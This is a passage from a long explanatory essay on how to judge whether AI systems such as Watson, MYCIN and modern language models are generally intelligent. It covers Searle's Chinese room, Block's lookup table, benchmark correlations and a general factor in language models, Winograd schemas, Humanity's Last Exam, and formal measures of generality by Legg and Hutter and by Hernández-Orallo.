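Jennings was less sure. In an article that Darwinian Conservatism quotes, he wrote that Watson's technique sounded just like his own: it picked out key words, searched its memory for associations, checked them against the context and buzzed when its confidence was high enough. He also called this an "instant, intuitive process" for a human player, so he could not observe most of its steps. His account is good evidence that playing *Jeopardy!* feels like retrieval, but much weaker evidence about how his brain arrives at an answer.

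### Searle and the Chinese room

A week or so after the match, the philosopher John Searle argued in a *Wall Street Journal* piece headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" that Watson had understood nothing. His argument applies to any computer program, however few mistakes it makes, so it does not depend on Watson's errors about Toronto and Eyser's leg. The extracts quoted in *Just FYI* on Brad Warthen's blog do not mention either error.

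The argument dates from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program answers that he didn't, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. It can do this because it contains a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story.

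Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. He identifies them by their shapes, follows the rules and passes other symbols back. Without his knowing it, the symbols coming in are questions about a story and the ones he returns are answers, as good as those of a native speaker. Yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, sets out the reasoning in roughly this form:

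1. If running the right program is enough to understand Chinese, then anything that runs the program comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore running the program is not enough to understand Chinese.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) supports the second premise by arguing that a program manipulates symbols according to their form, while a brain attaches meaning to them. He claims that running a program is therefore never sufficient on its own for thinking. He allows that machines can think, since human beings are biological machines, and writes that for all anyone knows a thinking machine could be made of silicon.

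The most common objection is the systems reply. Its proponents accept that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the notes he makes. They compare him to a computer's central processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands anything by itself. In their view, the whole system understands Chinese.

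Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that a certain symbol means "hamburger". Searle also thinks the reply assumes what it needs to prove. The only reason to believe the system understands Chinese is that its answers are good, and the question is whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

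Several critics are not satisfied with this. Block and the philosopher David Cole have argued that if the man memorised the program, his head might contain two minds, one that understands only English and one that understands only Chinese. Cole asks what would happen if people outside the room asked "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would express memories and opinions that come from the program, and would not be about Searle. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would then be no more relevant than one person's ignorance of what another is thinking.

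The critics are right that the man's failure to understand does not show that nothing in the room understands. But this does not show that there is a second mind, and the case for one rests on the rich conversation that Cole imagines. Watson provides much less evidence of a mind, since it returned only a short answer to each clue and had no personal history to express. Even someone who accepts the systems reply may therefore doubt that Watson contained a mind that could understand.

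Other critics agree with Searle that the Chinese room lacks understanding, but think a computer with cameras, microphones and limbs could learn what a hamburger is by handling one. If they are right, Watson did not understand the questions because it received only text, not because it was a computer.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block was one of the first to press the systems reply against Searle, but he also thinks the inner process matters. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. He was criticizing a version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

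Block imagines that programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's contributions are all sensible. A machine stores these conversations. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It will respond sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever joke, one of the programmers thought of that joke and put it on the list.

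Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man appears to play brilliantly, but the skill belongs to his opponents. If people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, Block would count the intelligence as its own, so he is not claiming that every intelligent machine merely displays the intelligence of its makers.

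The list would be enormous. Block supposes, admitting that the figure is arbitrary, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then 10<sup>15</sup> multiplied by itself 100 times, or 10<sup>1500</sup>. He also describes a more economical machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might type. Only the judge's sentences then multiply the possibilities:

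| Sentences the judge has typed | Replies the machine must have stored for that point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 6 | 10<sup>90</sup> |
| 50 (one hour) | 10<sup>750</sup> |

The observable universe contains very roughly 10<sup>80</sup> particles, so the machine would run out of material by the judge's sixth sentence. Even if the judge could choose from only a thousand sentences at each turn, an hour's conversation would require 10<sup>150</sup> replies.

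Many people respond that a machine that cannot exist is irrelevant, but whether they are right depends on the claim at issue. Block was attacking the definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to respond sensibly. One imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition, even if the laws of physics rule it out. But a judge in a real Turing test is looking for evidence about the machine in front of her, and she can safely ignore the possibility that it contains Block's table, since no real machine can. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing in this way. They deny that he was offering a definition and argue that his test needs to work only in the actual world.

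Block suggests that a smaller machine might also pass the test. Ordinary people get bored, misread sentences and ramble, so a modest set of stored replies and some conversational tricks might be enough to imitate one. If so, that would also weaken the test as evidence. McDermott objects that Block replaces a precisely described machine with a vague set of tricks that nobody has shown to be sufficient.

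Someone might amend the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without the number of possibilities growing unmanageably large. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had held that the task of intelligence is to avoid such growth. Block replies that the amendment concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on how the machine works inside. This seems right, because anyone who rejects the table for how it produces its answers has accepted that the internal process matters.

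McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, doubts that the table is obviously unintelligent. If researchers one day wrote a program that accurately modeled a human mind, software could work out the program's reply to every possible input and store the results, as programmers often do to speed up a calculation. No human author would have thought of the replies. McDermott argues that people should attribute to the table whatever mental states they would attribute to the program. His argument depends on such a model being possible, which Searle would deny. One could also reply that the thinking took place when the software worked out the answers, and that the table only preserves them. But McDermott shows that Block's verdict depends partly on where the entries came from, not just on the fact that they are looked up.

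### Restricted and unrestricted questions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test in his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, arguing that it is very demanding as long as the judge may ask about anything. To answer a joke, a riddle or a question about an imaginary situation, a machine needs a great deal of knowledge about the world and has to connect it in ways nobody could prepare in advance. A short conversation can therefore reveal a lot, because the machine has to be ready for any question the judge might have asked. Dennett thought the test loses this advantage once someone restricts the questions.

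Dennett's example was CYRUS, a program that Janet Kolodner wrote at Yale. It stored information about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, President Carter's secretary of state, and answered questions in English as if it were Vance. It did this well enough to impress an audience. Dennett then asked it whether it had ever met a female head of state, and it could answer neither yes nor no. It could answer many similar questions, but it could not connect what it had stored about Vance's meetings with the fact that some political leaders are women. Someone who had seen only the successful answers would probably have overestimated the program.

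Cole finds a similar gap in Searle's argument. Schank's program could answer only a few questions about what had happened in a restaurant, but Searle wanted his conclusion to cover a program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test. It is easy to believe that the restaurant program understands nothing, but harder to believe this of a system that could discuss its breakfast, childhood and political opinions for an hour.

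*Jeopardy!* restricts questions in a different way from a demonstration of CYRUS. Its clues cover a huge range of subjects and contain puns, rhymes and indirect references. In one of Ferrucci's examples, a man hears that George Mallory's body has been found and says he still thinks he was first. To answer "Edmund Hillary", a contestant has to infer that the clue is about Mount Everest, which it does not mention. CYRUS could never have attempted such a clue. But almost every clue asks for a short factual answer, and contestants don't have to explain it or consider what would follow if a detail were different. A judge in an unrestricted test could have asked Watson whether a gymnast with two legs would have been odd, or which country Toronto is in. The match is therefore good evidence that Watson could answer questions on many subjects, but it provides little evidence of how Watson would have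 handled a follow-up question. Ferrucci's slides list interactive dialogue as one of the things the team still had to add.

### Whether the inner process matters

If only performance matters, as Pennachin and Goertzel believe, then Watson's use of statistics to rank pieces of text does not count against it, but its limited range does. It played one game, in a form that suited it, and people had to adapt it for any other work, including its later medical versions. Ferrucci did not claim more. "My goal was to simply solve a task," he told Discover in *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy*. By this standard, Watson was a very capable narrow system.

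If the inner process matters too, critics need to say which processes disqualify a machine. Block disqualifies a machine that only repeats what its programmers prepared for the occasion. Watson did not do that, since no one at IBM had stored "cytoplasm" as the reply to the clue about cell division, and the system had learned for itself how much weight to give different kinds of evidence. But people had written all the texts it searched and designed the components that scored them. Block says that intelligence requires "richness" of processing, perhaps including general principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he cannot say exactly what this richness is, so his argument does not settle whether Watson qualifies as intelligent.

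Searle's Chinese room argument implies that Watson understood nothing, but it implies the same of every program. A program that could do any job, learn any subject and hold its own in any conversation would, according to him, understand no more than a pocket calculator. So even if he is right, he has not shown that Watson was narrow. Most definitions of general intelligence concern what a system can do, and Searle allows that a program might do everything in the Chinese room that a native speaker could. Someone who accepts his argument could consistently believe that a future program will have general intelligence without understanding anything.

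Consciousness is a separate question from understanding. Searle later presented the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this. A program might understand language without being conscious, and a robot could perhaps have the consciousness of a dog without understanding a sentence.

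The claim that Watson did not know it had won combines separate questions about information, understanding and consciousness. Watson kept track of the scores and used them to decide its bets, so in that thin sense it had the information. Its understanding was limited because it had no wider knowledge of what a contest is or why anyone would want to win one, at least none that it could use outside the game. Whether it felt anything when it won is a question about consciousness, and its answers to clues provide no evidence either way.

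Even people who care only about performance have a reason to examine a system's design, because it can reveal where the system is likely to fail. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote in 2010 that judging whether a candidate answer was the right type was a common source of critical errors. A few months later, Watson answered "Picasso" when the clue asked for a period of art, and "Toronto" when the category was U.S. cities.

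## What a high score shows about untested abilities

Critics could judge Watson partly by its design, because IBM had described how it worked. People assessing other AI systems often know much less about the design and have to rely on scores. How much a score shows about untested abilities depends partly on whether a person or a machine took the test.

### Why exam results say more about people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and it is the basis of the g-factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation between human mental tests of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.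 A single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's results.

When scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.5, one score is a useful but rough guide to the other. Suppose a woman's vocabulary score is two standard deviations above average, which puts her ahead of about 98% of people. The best guess for her score on a spatial puzzle test is then one standard deviation above average, ahead of about 84%, but she could easily do much better or worse.

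Psychologists disagree about why the tests correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a single mental capacity that causes it. Some psychologists believe in such a capacity. Others think each test draws on many small abilities, and the tests correlate because they share some of them. Still others think different abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. An employer who uses an exam to choose between applicants can rely on the correlation without knowing its cause, provided that the applicants resemble the people in whom psychologists found it.

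A high score on one test may not indicate a machine's other abilities as it would a person's. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* uses vocabulary as an example. Vocabulary tests can indicate intelligence in people because word knowledge tends to go with other abilities. Even among people, the test can mislead if a child who grew up speaking Spanish takes it in English. A machine's designers determine its vocabulary, so the size of that vocabulary is no sign of how well the machine can learn or reason.

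Practice can also weaken the link between a score and other abilities. According to a College Board figure cited in the same article, 20 hours of practice raises scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, by 115 points. Language models have had access to far more practice material than a student could memorise in that time.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the systems under consideration are generally intelligent, and that a general system has a 90% chance of scoring high on some test. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can then give the probability that a high-scoring system is general, but only if we also know how often narrow systems score high.

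In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 are general, and 90 of those score high. If 5% of the 900 narrow systems also score high, that adds 45 systems, so 90 of the 135 high scorers, or 67%, are general. If 60% of the narrow systems score high, that adds 540, so only 90 of 630, or 14%, are general.

| Share of narrow systems that score high | Narrow high scorers | General high scorers | Chance that a high scorer is general |
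|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 60% | 540 | 90 | 14% |
| 90% | 810 | 90 | 10% |

General systems do equally well in every row. In the last row, narrow systems do just as well, so a high score leaves the probability that a system is general at its starting value of 10%. If narrow systems did better than general ones, a high score would count against generality. For example, someone who receives a thousand correct long multiplications within a second can be fairly sure that they came from a calculator, which is a narrow system.

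In *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests that AI scientists of earlier decades would have thought only a general intelligence could win at *Jeopardy!* Watson won without being one, and Armstrong thinks it needed only large amounts of data and clever algorithms. The earlier scientists had in effect assumed that few or no narrow systems could score high, as in the first row of the table. Watson's victory was evidence against that assumption, much as Deep Blue's was for chess. Armstrong's judgment that Watson is not a general intelligence doesn't depend on any such calculation, since anyone can check it against Watson's design. The same caution about high scores applies to later systems that win quizzes and whose workings are harder to inspect.

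Armstrong also gives a reason to doubt the 90% figure. He points out that people with mild autism have general intelligence but still have difficulty with social skills. A generally intelligent machine might likewise do badly on a particular test, so a low score does not prove that a system is narrow.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* calls any inference from success to general intelligence a logical fallacy, because a system can reach the right answer in many ways. In the paper's analogy, cookies missing from a jar do not reveal who took them. A high score therefore cannot prove general intelligence, but it can make it more likely, just as missing cookies make it more likely that the culprit was someone who could reach the jar. The objection is strongest when narrow systems could easily get the same score.

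Builders can create such a route by preparing a system for a particular test. Ilić and Gignac describe a different challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in response to Watson's 2011 victory on *Jeopardy!* Experts on human intelligence would put together a new set of IQ tests. At the first level, engineers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests, as IBM had done for *Jeopardy!* At the second, the computer would have to use its existing algorithms and organise the information itself. Detterman would count only success at the second level as true intelligence. That level is meant to move the test towards the first row of the table.

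Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models have to some extent met this second challenge, because researchers know not to train models on the tests used to assess them. Their argument depends on developers being willing and able to keep the tests out of the training data. Published questions, from medical examinations as much as from puzzles, tend to end up in the text on which companies train their models.

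### A general factor in language models

Researchers can look for correlations between tests in machines as well as in people. If language models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, that is a reason, independent of human data, to draw conclusions about a model's other abilities from a single score.

Ilić and Gignac did this with scores they downloaded in March 2024 for models that developers had shared on the website Hugging Face. After removing near-duplicates, they had 591 models and 12 tests, which covered mathematics, reading, common-sense reasoning and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, and one factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. Both figures were higher than in people.

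Part of the difference may come from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so its score contains less random error than a person's. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human IQ battery, since all used text and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their result "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only learned expertise.

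Later studies also found a dominant factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 reasoning tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. Krakauer compiled published scores from several developers' reports and from outside evaluations.

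| Study | Models | Tests | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and tests. The studies are also not fully independent, because Kearns took his scores from the same Hugging Face leaderboard as Ilić and Gignac, and Zhu's scores and those for the 156 models both come from Artificial Analysis. Zhu's 96 entries include some models several times, at different settings for how long the model reasons before answering. But the general result does not depend on any one study.

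The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, turns the same pattern into a single score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale to compare models that have taken different tests. Because the method assumes a single scale, the index is evidence for a general factor only to the extent that the scale fits the results. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which describes a version built from 39 benchmarks, a model's index score predicts its results on the individual benchmarks very well. When Epoch AI analysed the underlying scores without assuming a single scale, one component captured about half of the variation. That is close to the human figure and well below those in the table, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included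 video, games and operating a computer.

In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different tests. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A good score in one category therefore predicts a good score in another fairly well, at least for the kinds of models and tests that Epoch AI includes.

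### General ability, size or shared training

Kearns argues that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found mostly stands in for model size. Language models improve predictably as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data and computing power. Larger models would then do better on almost everything, which would make their scores correlate across tests. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

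Kearns's results do not fully support this. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of size, 0.48, is still substantial, about what psychologists find between tests in people. He also reports that the dominant factor split into three large ones when his statistical model included size and allowed for a curved relationship between ability and score. But he found nearly the same three factors when he allowed for the curve and left size out, which suggests that including size did not cause the split.

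Size and general ability also may not be rival explanations, since size could be what gives a model general ability. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in their general factor, and that adding more parameters helped less as models grew.

Time has a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparing models across a long period will make benchmarks look more closely related than they are among current models. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, and adjusting for date cut the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to just under 60%. In Krakauer's much smaller sample, removing the trend over time reduced the share from 90% to 77%. The general factor remains in both studies after these adjustments, but it is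 weaker.

Krakauer believes that the factor has also weakened as developers have begun to specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from the period when models that reason at length before answering appeared. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change, and the share stayed above 90% when he analysed all his models together.

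Shared training is harder to rule out. Developers train their models on overlapping internet text and try to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers fund work on each because customers want them all.

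Epoch AI's data contain a little evidence for the contingent world. After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a second, weaker one that mainly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from others. Relative to their general level, the Claude models were better at operating computers and carrying out tasks with many steps, and worse at vision and some advanced mathematics. This pattern matches what Anthropic was generally thought to be concentrating on. If improvement in one area automatically spread to all the others, a company's priorities should have less effect on its models' relative strengths. Epoch AI does not consider the evidence very strong, and the component was only borderline significant.

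Whether the deep or the contingent world is real makes little difference for predicting a model's score on another familiar benchmark, but it matters a great deal for abilities that nobody has tested. A high general score is a reason to expect success at an unusual task in the deep world, but only at tasks where developers have done the work in the contingent world. Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and does not appear in the training data, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what would be unusual.

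A general factor would not by itself show that language models have general intelligence, even in the deep world. It describes how models differ from one another, not how much any of them can do. If someone tested a thousand pocket calculators of varying quality on addition, multiplication and division, the well-made ones would probably do better on all three. That would produce a strong general factor, but every calculator would still be narrow.

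The factor also does not extend to other kinds of systems. MYCIN and Watson were not language models of the type studied, and their success at one task predicted little about others. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's warning that narrow models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". So a high score on a medical benchmark is better evidence of wide ability when it comes from a general-purpose language model than from a program built for medicine.

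### Winograd schemas

Test designers can try to prevent narrow systems from succeeding. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made up of *Winograd schemas*, named after Terry Winograd, whose work supplied the original example. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* quotes a schema whose first sentence is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second sentence replaces "feared" with "advocated".

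The task is to say who "they" refers to, which is the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a program that relied on grammar alone would choose the same group each time and get one wrong. A person uses her knowledge of why a council might refuse a permit. Levesque and his colleagues hoped that a machine would need this knowledge too, and that statistics about which words occur together would not be enough.

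*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2023) reports that by 2019 several language models had exceeded 90% accuracy on the challenge after researchers trained them further on problems of the same kind. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the article, had helped Levesque develop the challenge.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* suggests how a model might succeed without common sense. In ordinary text, "feared" might appear more often with councilmen and "advocated" with demonstrators, and a model could choose the stronger association. WinoGrande, a later and larger test of the same type, was meant to be harder to solve this way, but the article lists ten models that scored above 85% and argues that the scores cannot show which method any of them used.

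Ilić and Gignac's correlations add to the doubt about what such tests measure. In their data, WinoGrande scores correlated at 0.90 with scores on questions about health, and at between 0.47 and 0.73 with scores on the various mathematics tests. Kearns explains that if a test correlates as well with unrelated tests as with related ones, there is little evidence that it measures the particular ability it is meant to measure rather than performance on benchmarks in general. A high WinoGrande score was a good sign that a model would do well on knowledge questions, but not clear evidence that it had common sense.

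The models may have acquired some common sense, and a system with common sense would also have passed. But the designers had expected narrow systems to fail, and the test lost much of its value as evidence once there was a plausible way for such systems to pass. Unlike critics who dismissed chess after Deep Blue, Levesque and his colleagues had said beforehand which ability their test was supposed to require and why shortcuts should not work, which made it possible to find out where their reasoning had gone wrong.

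### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other academic fields. Specialists wrote the questions, and each has a definite answer that a grader can check. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, kept only questions that leading language models of the time had answered incorrectly.

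Phan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in a paper of the same name, wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not alone suggest AGI or the ability to carry out research independently. They wrote this while scores were still very low, so they were not downgrading the test because a machine had passed it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are also unwilling to infer general intelligence from any single test.

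In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 model scored 8.0% on the full set of questions, some of which include images. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5% on the same set without search or other tools. Some published results cover only the questions without images, and others allow tools, so they can't be compared directly with these two figures.

The low starting point exaggerates how little the early models knew, because the test's makers had removed the questions those models could answer. The rise is still impressive, because the remaining questions were hard for anyone outside the relevant specialism. It is also some evidence that current language models have wider abilities. In Zhu's data, benchmarks that imitate paid professional work correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as they did with one another. But those benchmarks are also fixed tasks with scoring rules, and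 Zhu did not examine how the models performed in actual jobs.

Human results offer little help in interpreting such a score. Specialists can answer questions in their own fields, but no one on record has known enough across those fields to answer more than a third of the exam unaided. Psychologists therefore have no people with comparable scores whose other abilities they could study.

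## How generality is defined and measured

Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects but only one kind of task, reading a question and answering it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence across every kind of task. They collected definitions from psychologists and found that most describe an individual succeeding at something in surroundings not fully known beforehand. They condensed these into a working definition, the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

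Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results, not by the particular abilities that produce them. One psychologist in their collection of definitions had defined intelligence partly as "knowledge possessed", and they ask whether that would make a library intelligent. In their view, knowledge contributes to intelligence only if its owner can use it for some purpose.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

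Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if she is right. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a player who learns from the results will eventually notice the bias and change her guess. Nobody needs to explain the goal to the agent, because the rewards show how well it is doing.

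The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in every environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided that the total reward has a limit. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) puts that limit at one.
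- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance events such as coin tosses.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments and, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, an average cannot count them all equally. Legg and Hutter had another reason to favour simple environments. They think an agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen so far, and an agent that does so will tend to score well under these weights.

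*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) identifies the highest-scoring agent as AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need calculations that no computer can complete. No program can find K for every environment, so nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, and the formula serves as a definition of intelligence rather than a practical test.

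### How much the weights decide

For example, if there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5, their weights in the formula would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | Reward at complexity 2 | Reward at complexity 3 | Reward at complexity 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.203 |
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Specialist in the middle environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
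| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |

The specialist in the simplest environment outscores the generalist, even though it earns no reward in the other two. It would also outscore an agent that was perfect in those two, which would score only 0.156. To match this specialist, the generalist would need a reward of about 0.62 in every environment. But if all three environments had the same weight, the generalist would score 0.5 and each specialist 0.33.

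With more environments, a single specialism usually matters less. But the weights also depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, and the formula doesn't specify a language. An environment that takes few bits to describe in one language may take many in another. If a different language reversed the complexities in the toy case, the two specialists at the ends of the scale would swap scores. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that someone could choose a language that makes any single environment determine almost the whole score. Legg and Hutter suggested a rule to prevent this, such as using the simplest possible machine to run the programs, but someone still has to choose the rule.

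Complexity also differs from difficulty. The rules of chess are short, and so is a program that plays perfectly by searching every line of play. K ignores how long a program takes to run, so chess against a perfect opponent has low complexity, although a human player would have little hope of winning. A long random sequence of pictures has high complexity, but a child could earn the reward if it comes from pressing the same button every time. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) mentions a recurring criticism that the weights do not measure difficulty.

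MYCIN and Watson would almost certainly score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because neither could play the coin game or learn from rewards in an unfamiliar setting. A short program that learned to exploit biased coins might score higher than both. MYCIN's skill with meningitis would hardly raise its score, because the measure gives less weight to environments that take longer to describe. If a clinic took 1,000 more bits to describe than the coin game, it would have about 10<sup>301</sup> times less weight. Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, which adds to their combined weight, but MYCIN could succeed in only a tiny fraction of them.

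### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, base their measure of generality on difficulty. They think the term "general intelligence" conflates how much an agent can do with how evenly it can do it. An assistant that handles every simple request but no hard ones is general without being very capable. The g-factor can't measure the generality of one agent, because it describes how scores vary across a group.

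Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define full generality as success on all tasks up to some level of difficulty. Their main example compares two agents that take six tasks of four questions each, and both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly. The first agent gets at least one question right in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. They still consider the second more general because it is reliable on easy questions and fails mainly on hard ones. The first has mixed results at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject area wrong.

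To measure this, they plot the share of tasks that an agent solves, ψ(h), against the difficulty of the tasks, h. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is the reciprocal of its spread, S:

Ψ = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ψ(h) dh  and  Γ = 1/S

Spread measures how far the curve is from a single sharp drop. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has the greatest possible generality. One formula for spread is S = √(2H − Ψ²), where H is the integral of h × ψ(h), so success on harder tasks adds more to H. The following three agents have the same capability.

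| What the agent solves | Capability Ψ | H | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Half the tasks at each difficulty up to 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only tasks of difficulty 2 to 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) uses a formula for spread that depends on how closely the difficulties of the tasks an agent solves cluster around their average. This formula gives the first and third agents equal generality, even though the third fails every easy task.

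A specialist in one subject typically solves only a small share of the tasks at each level of difficulty when tested on a broader field. MYCIN, for example, could advise on a difficult case of meningitis but not on a sprained ankle. If it were tested on the whole of medicine, both its capability and its generality would be low.

The result would be different if the test covered only meningitis, because generality here means having no gaps within the tasks tested. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report that on one benchmark, simple learning programs had about the same capability as humans and greater generality. That does not mean the programs had more general intelligence than people.

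The measure also requires a difficulty rating for each task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow this rating to be based either on what the task requires, such as the number of steps or amount of memory, or on the share of other agents that fail it. If those agents are people, multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head is very hard and recognising a face is easy. A machine with the opposite strengths would have low generality largely because it differs from people. The measure avoids Legg and Hutter's weights, but its results depend just as much on the choice of tasks and difficulties.

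### Levels of generality and ability profiles

Morris and colleagues (2024) proposed classifying AI systems as narrow or general and by level of performance. As summarised in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. In this scheme, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a virtuoso narrow system. Morris and colleagues classed the leading language models of the time only as emerging AGI.

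MYCIN and Watson are both narrow in this scheme, but their level depends on how the task is described. MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis compared favourably with those of faculty specialists, which suggests the expert level or higher, though ten cases are too few to be sure. Watson appears to reach the virtuoso level at *Jeopardy!*, but its level would be much lower for question answering in general, which includes follow-up questions and explanations.

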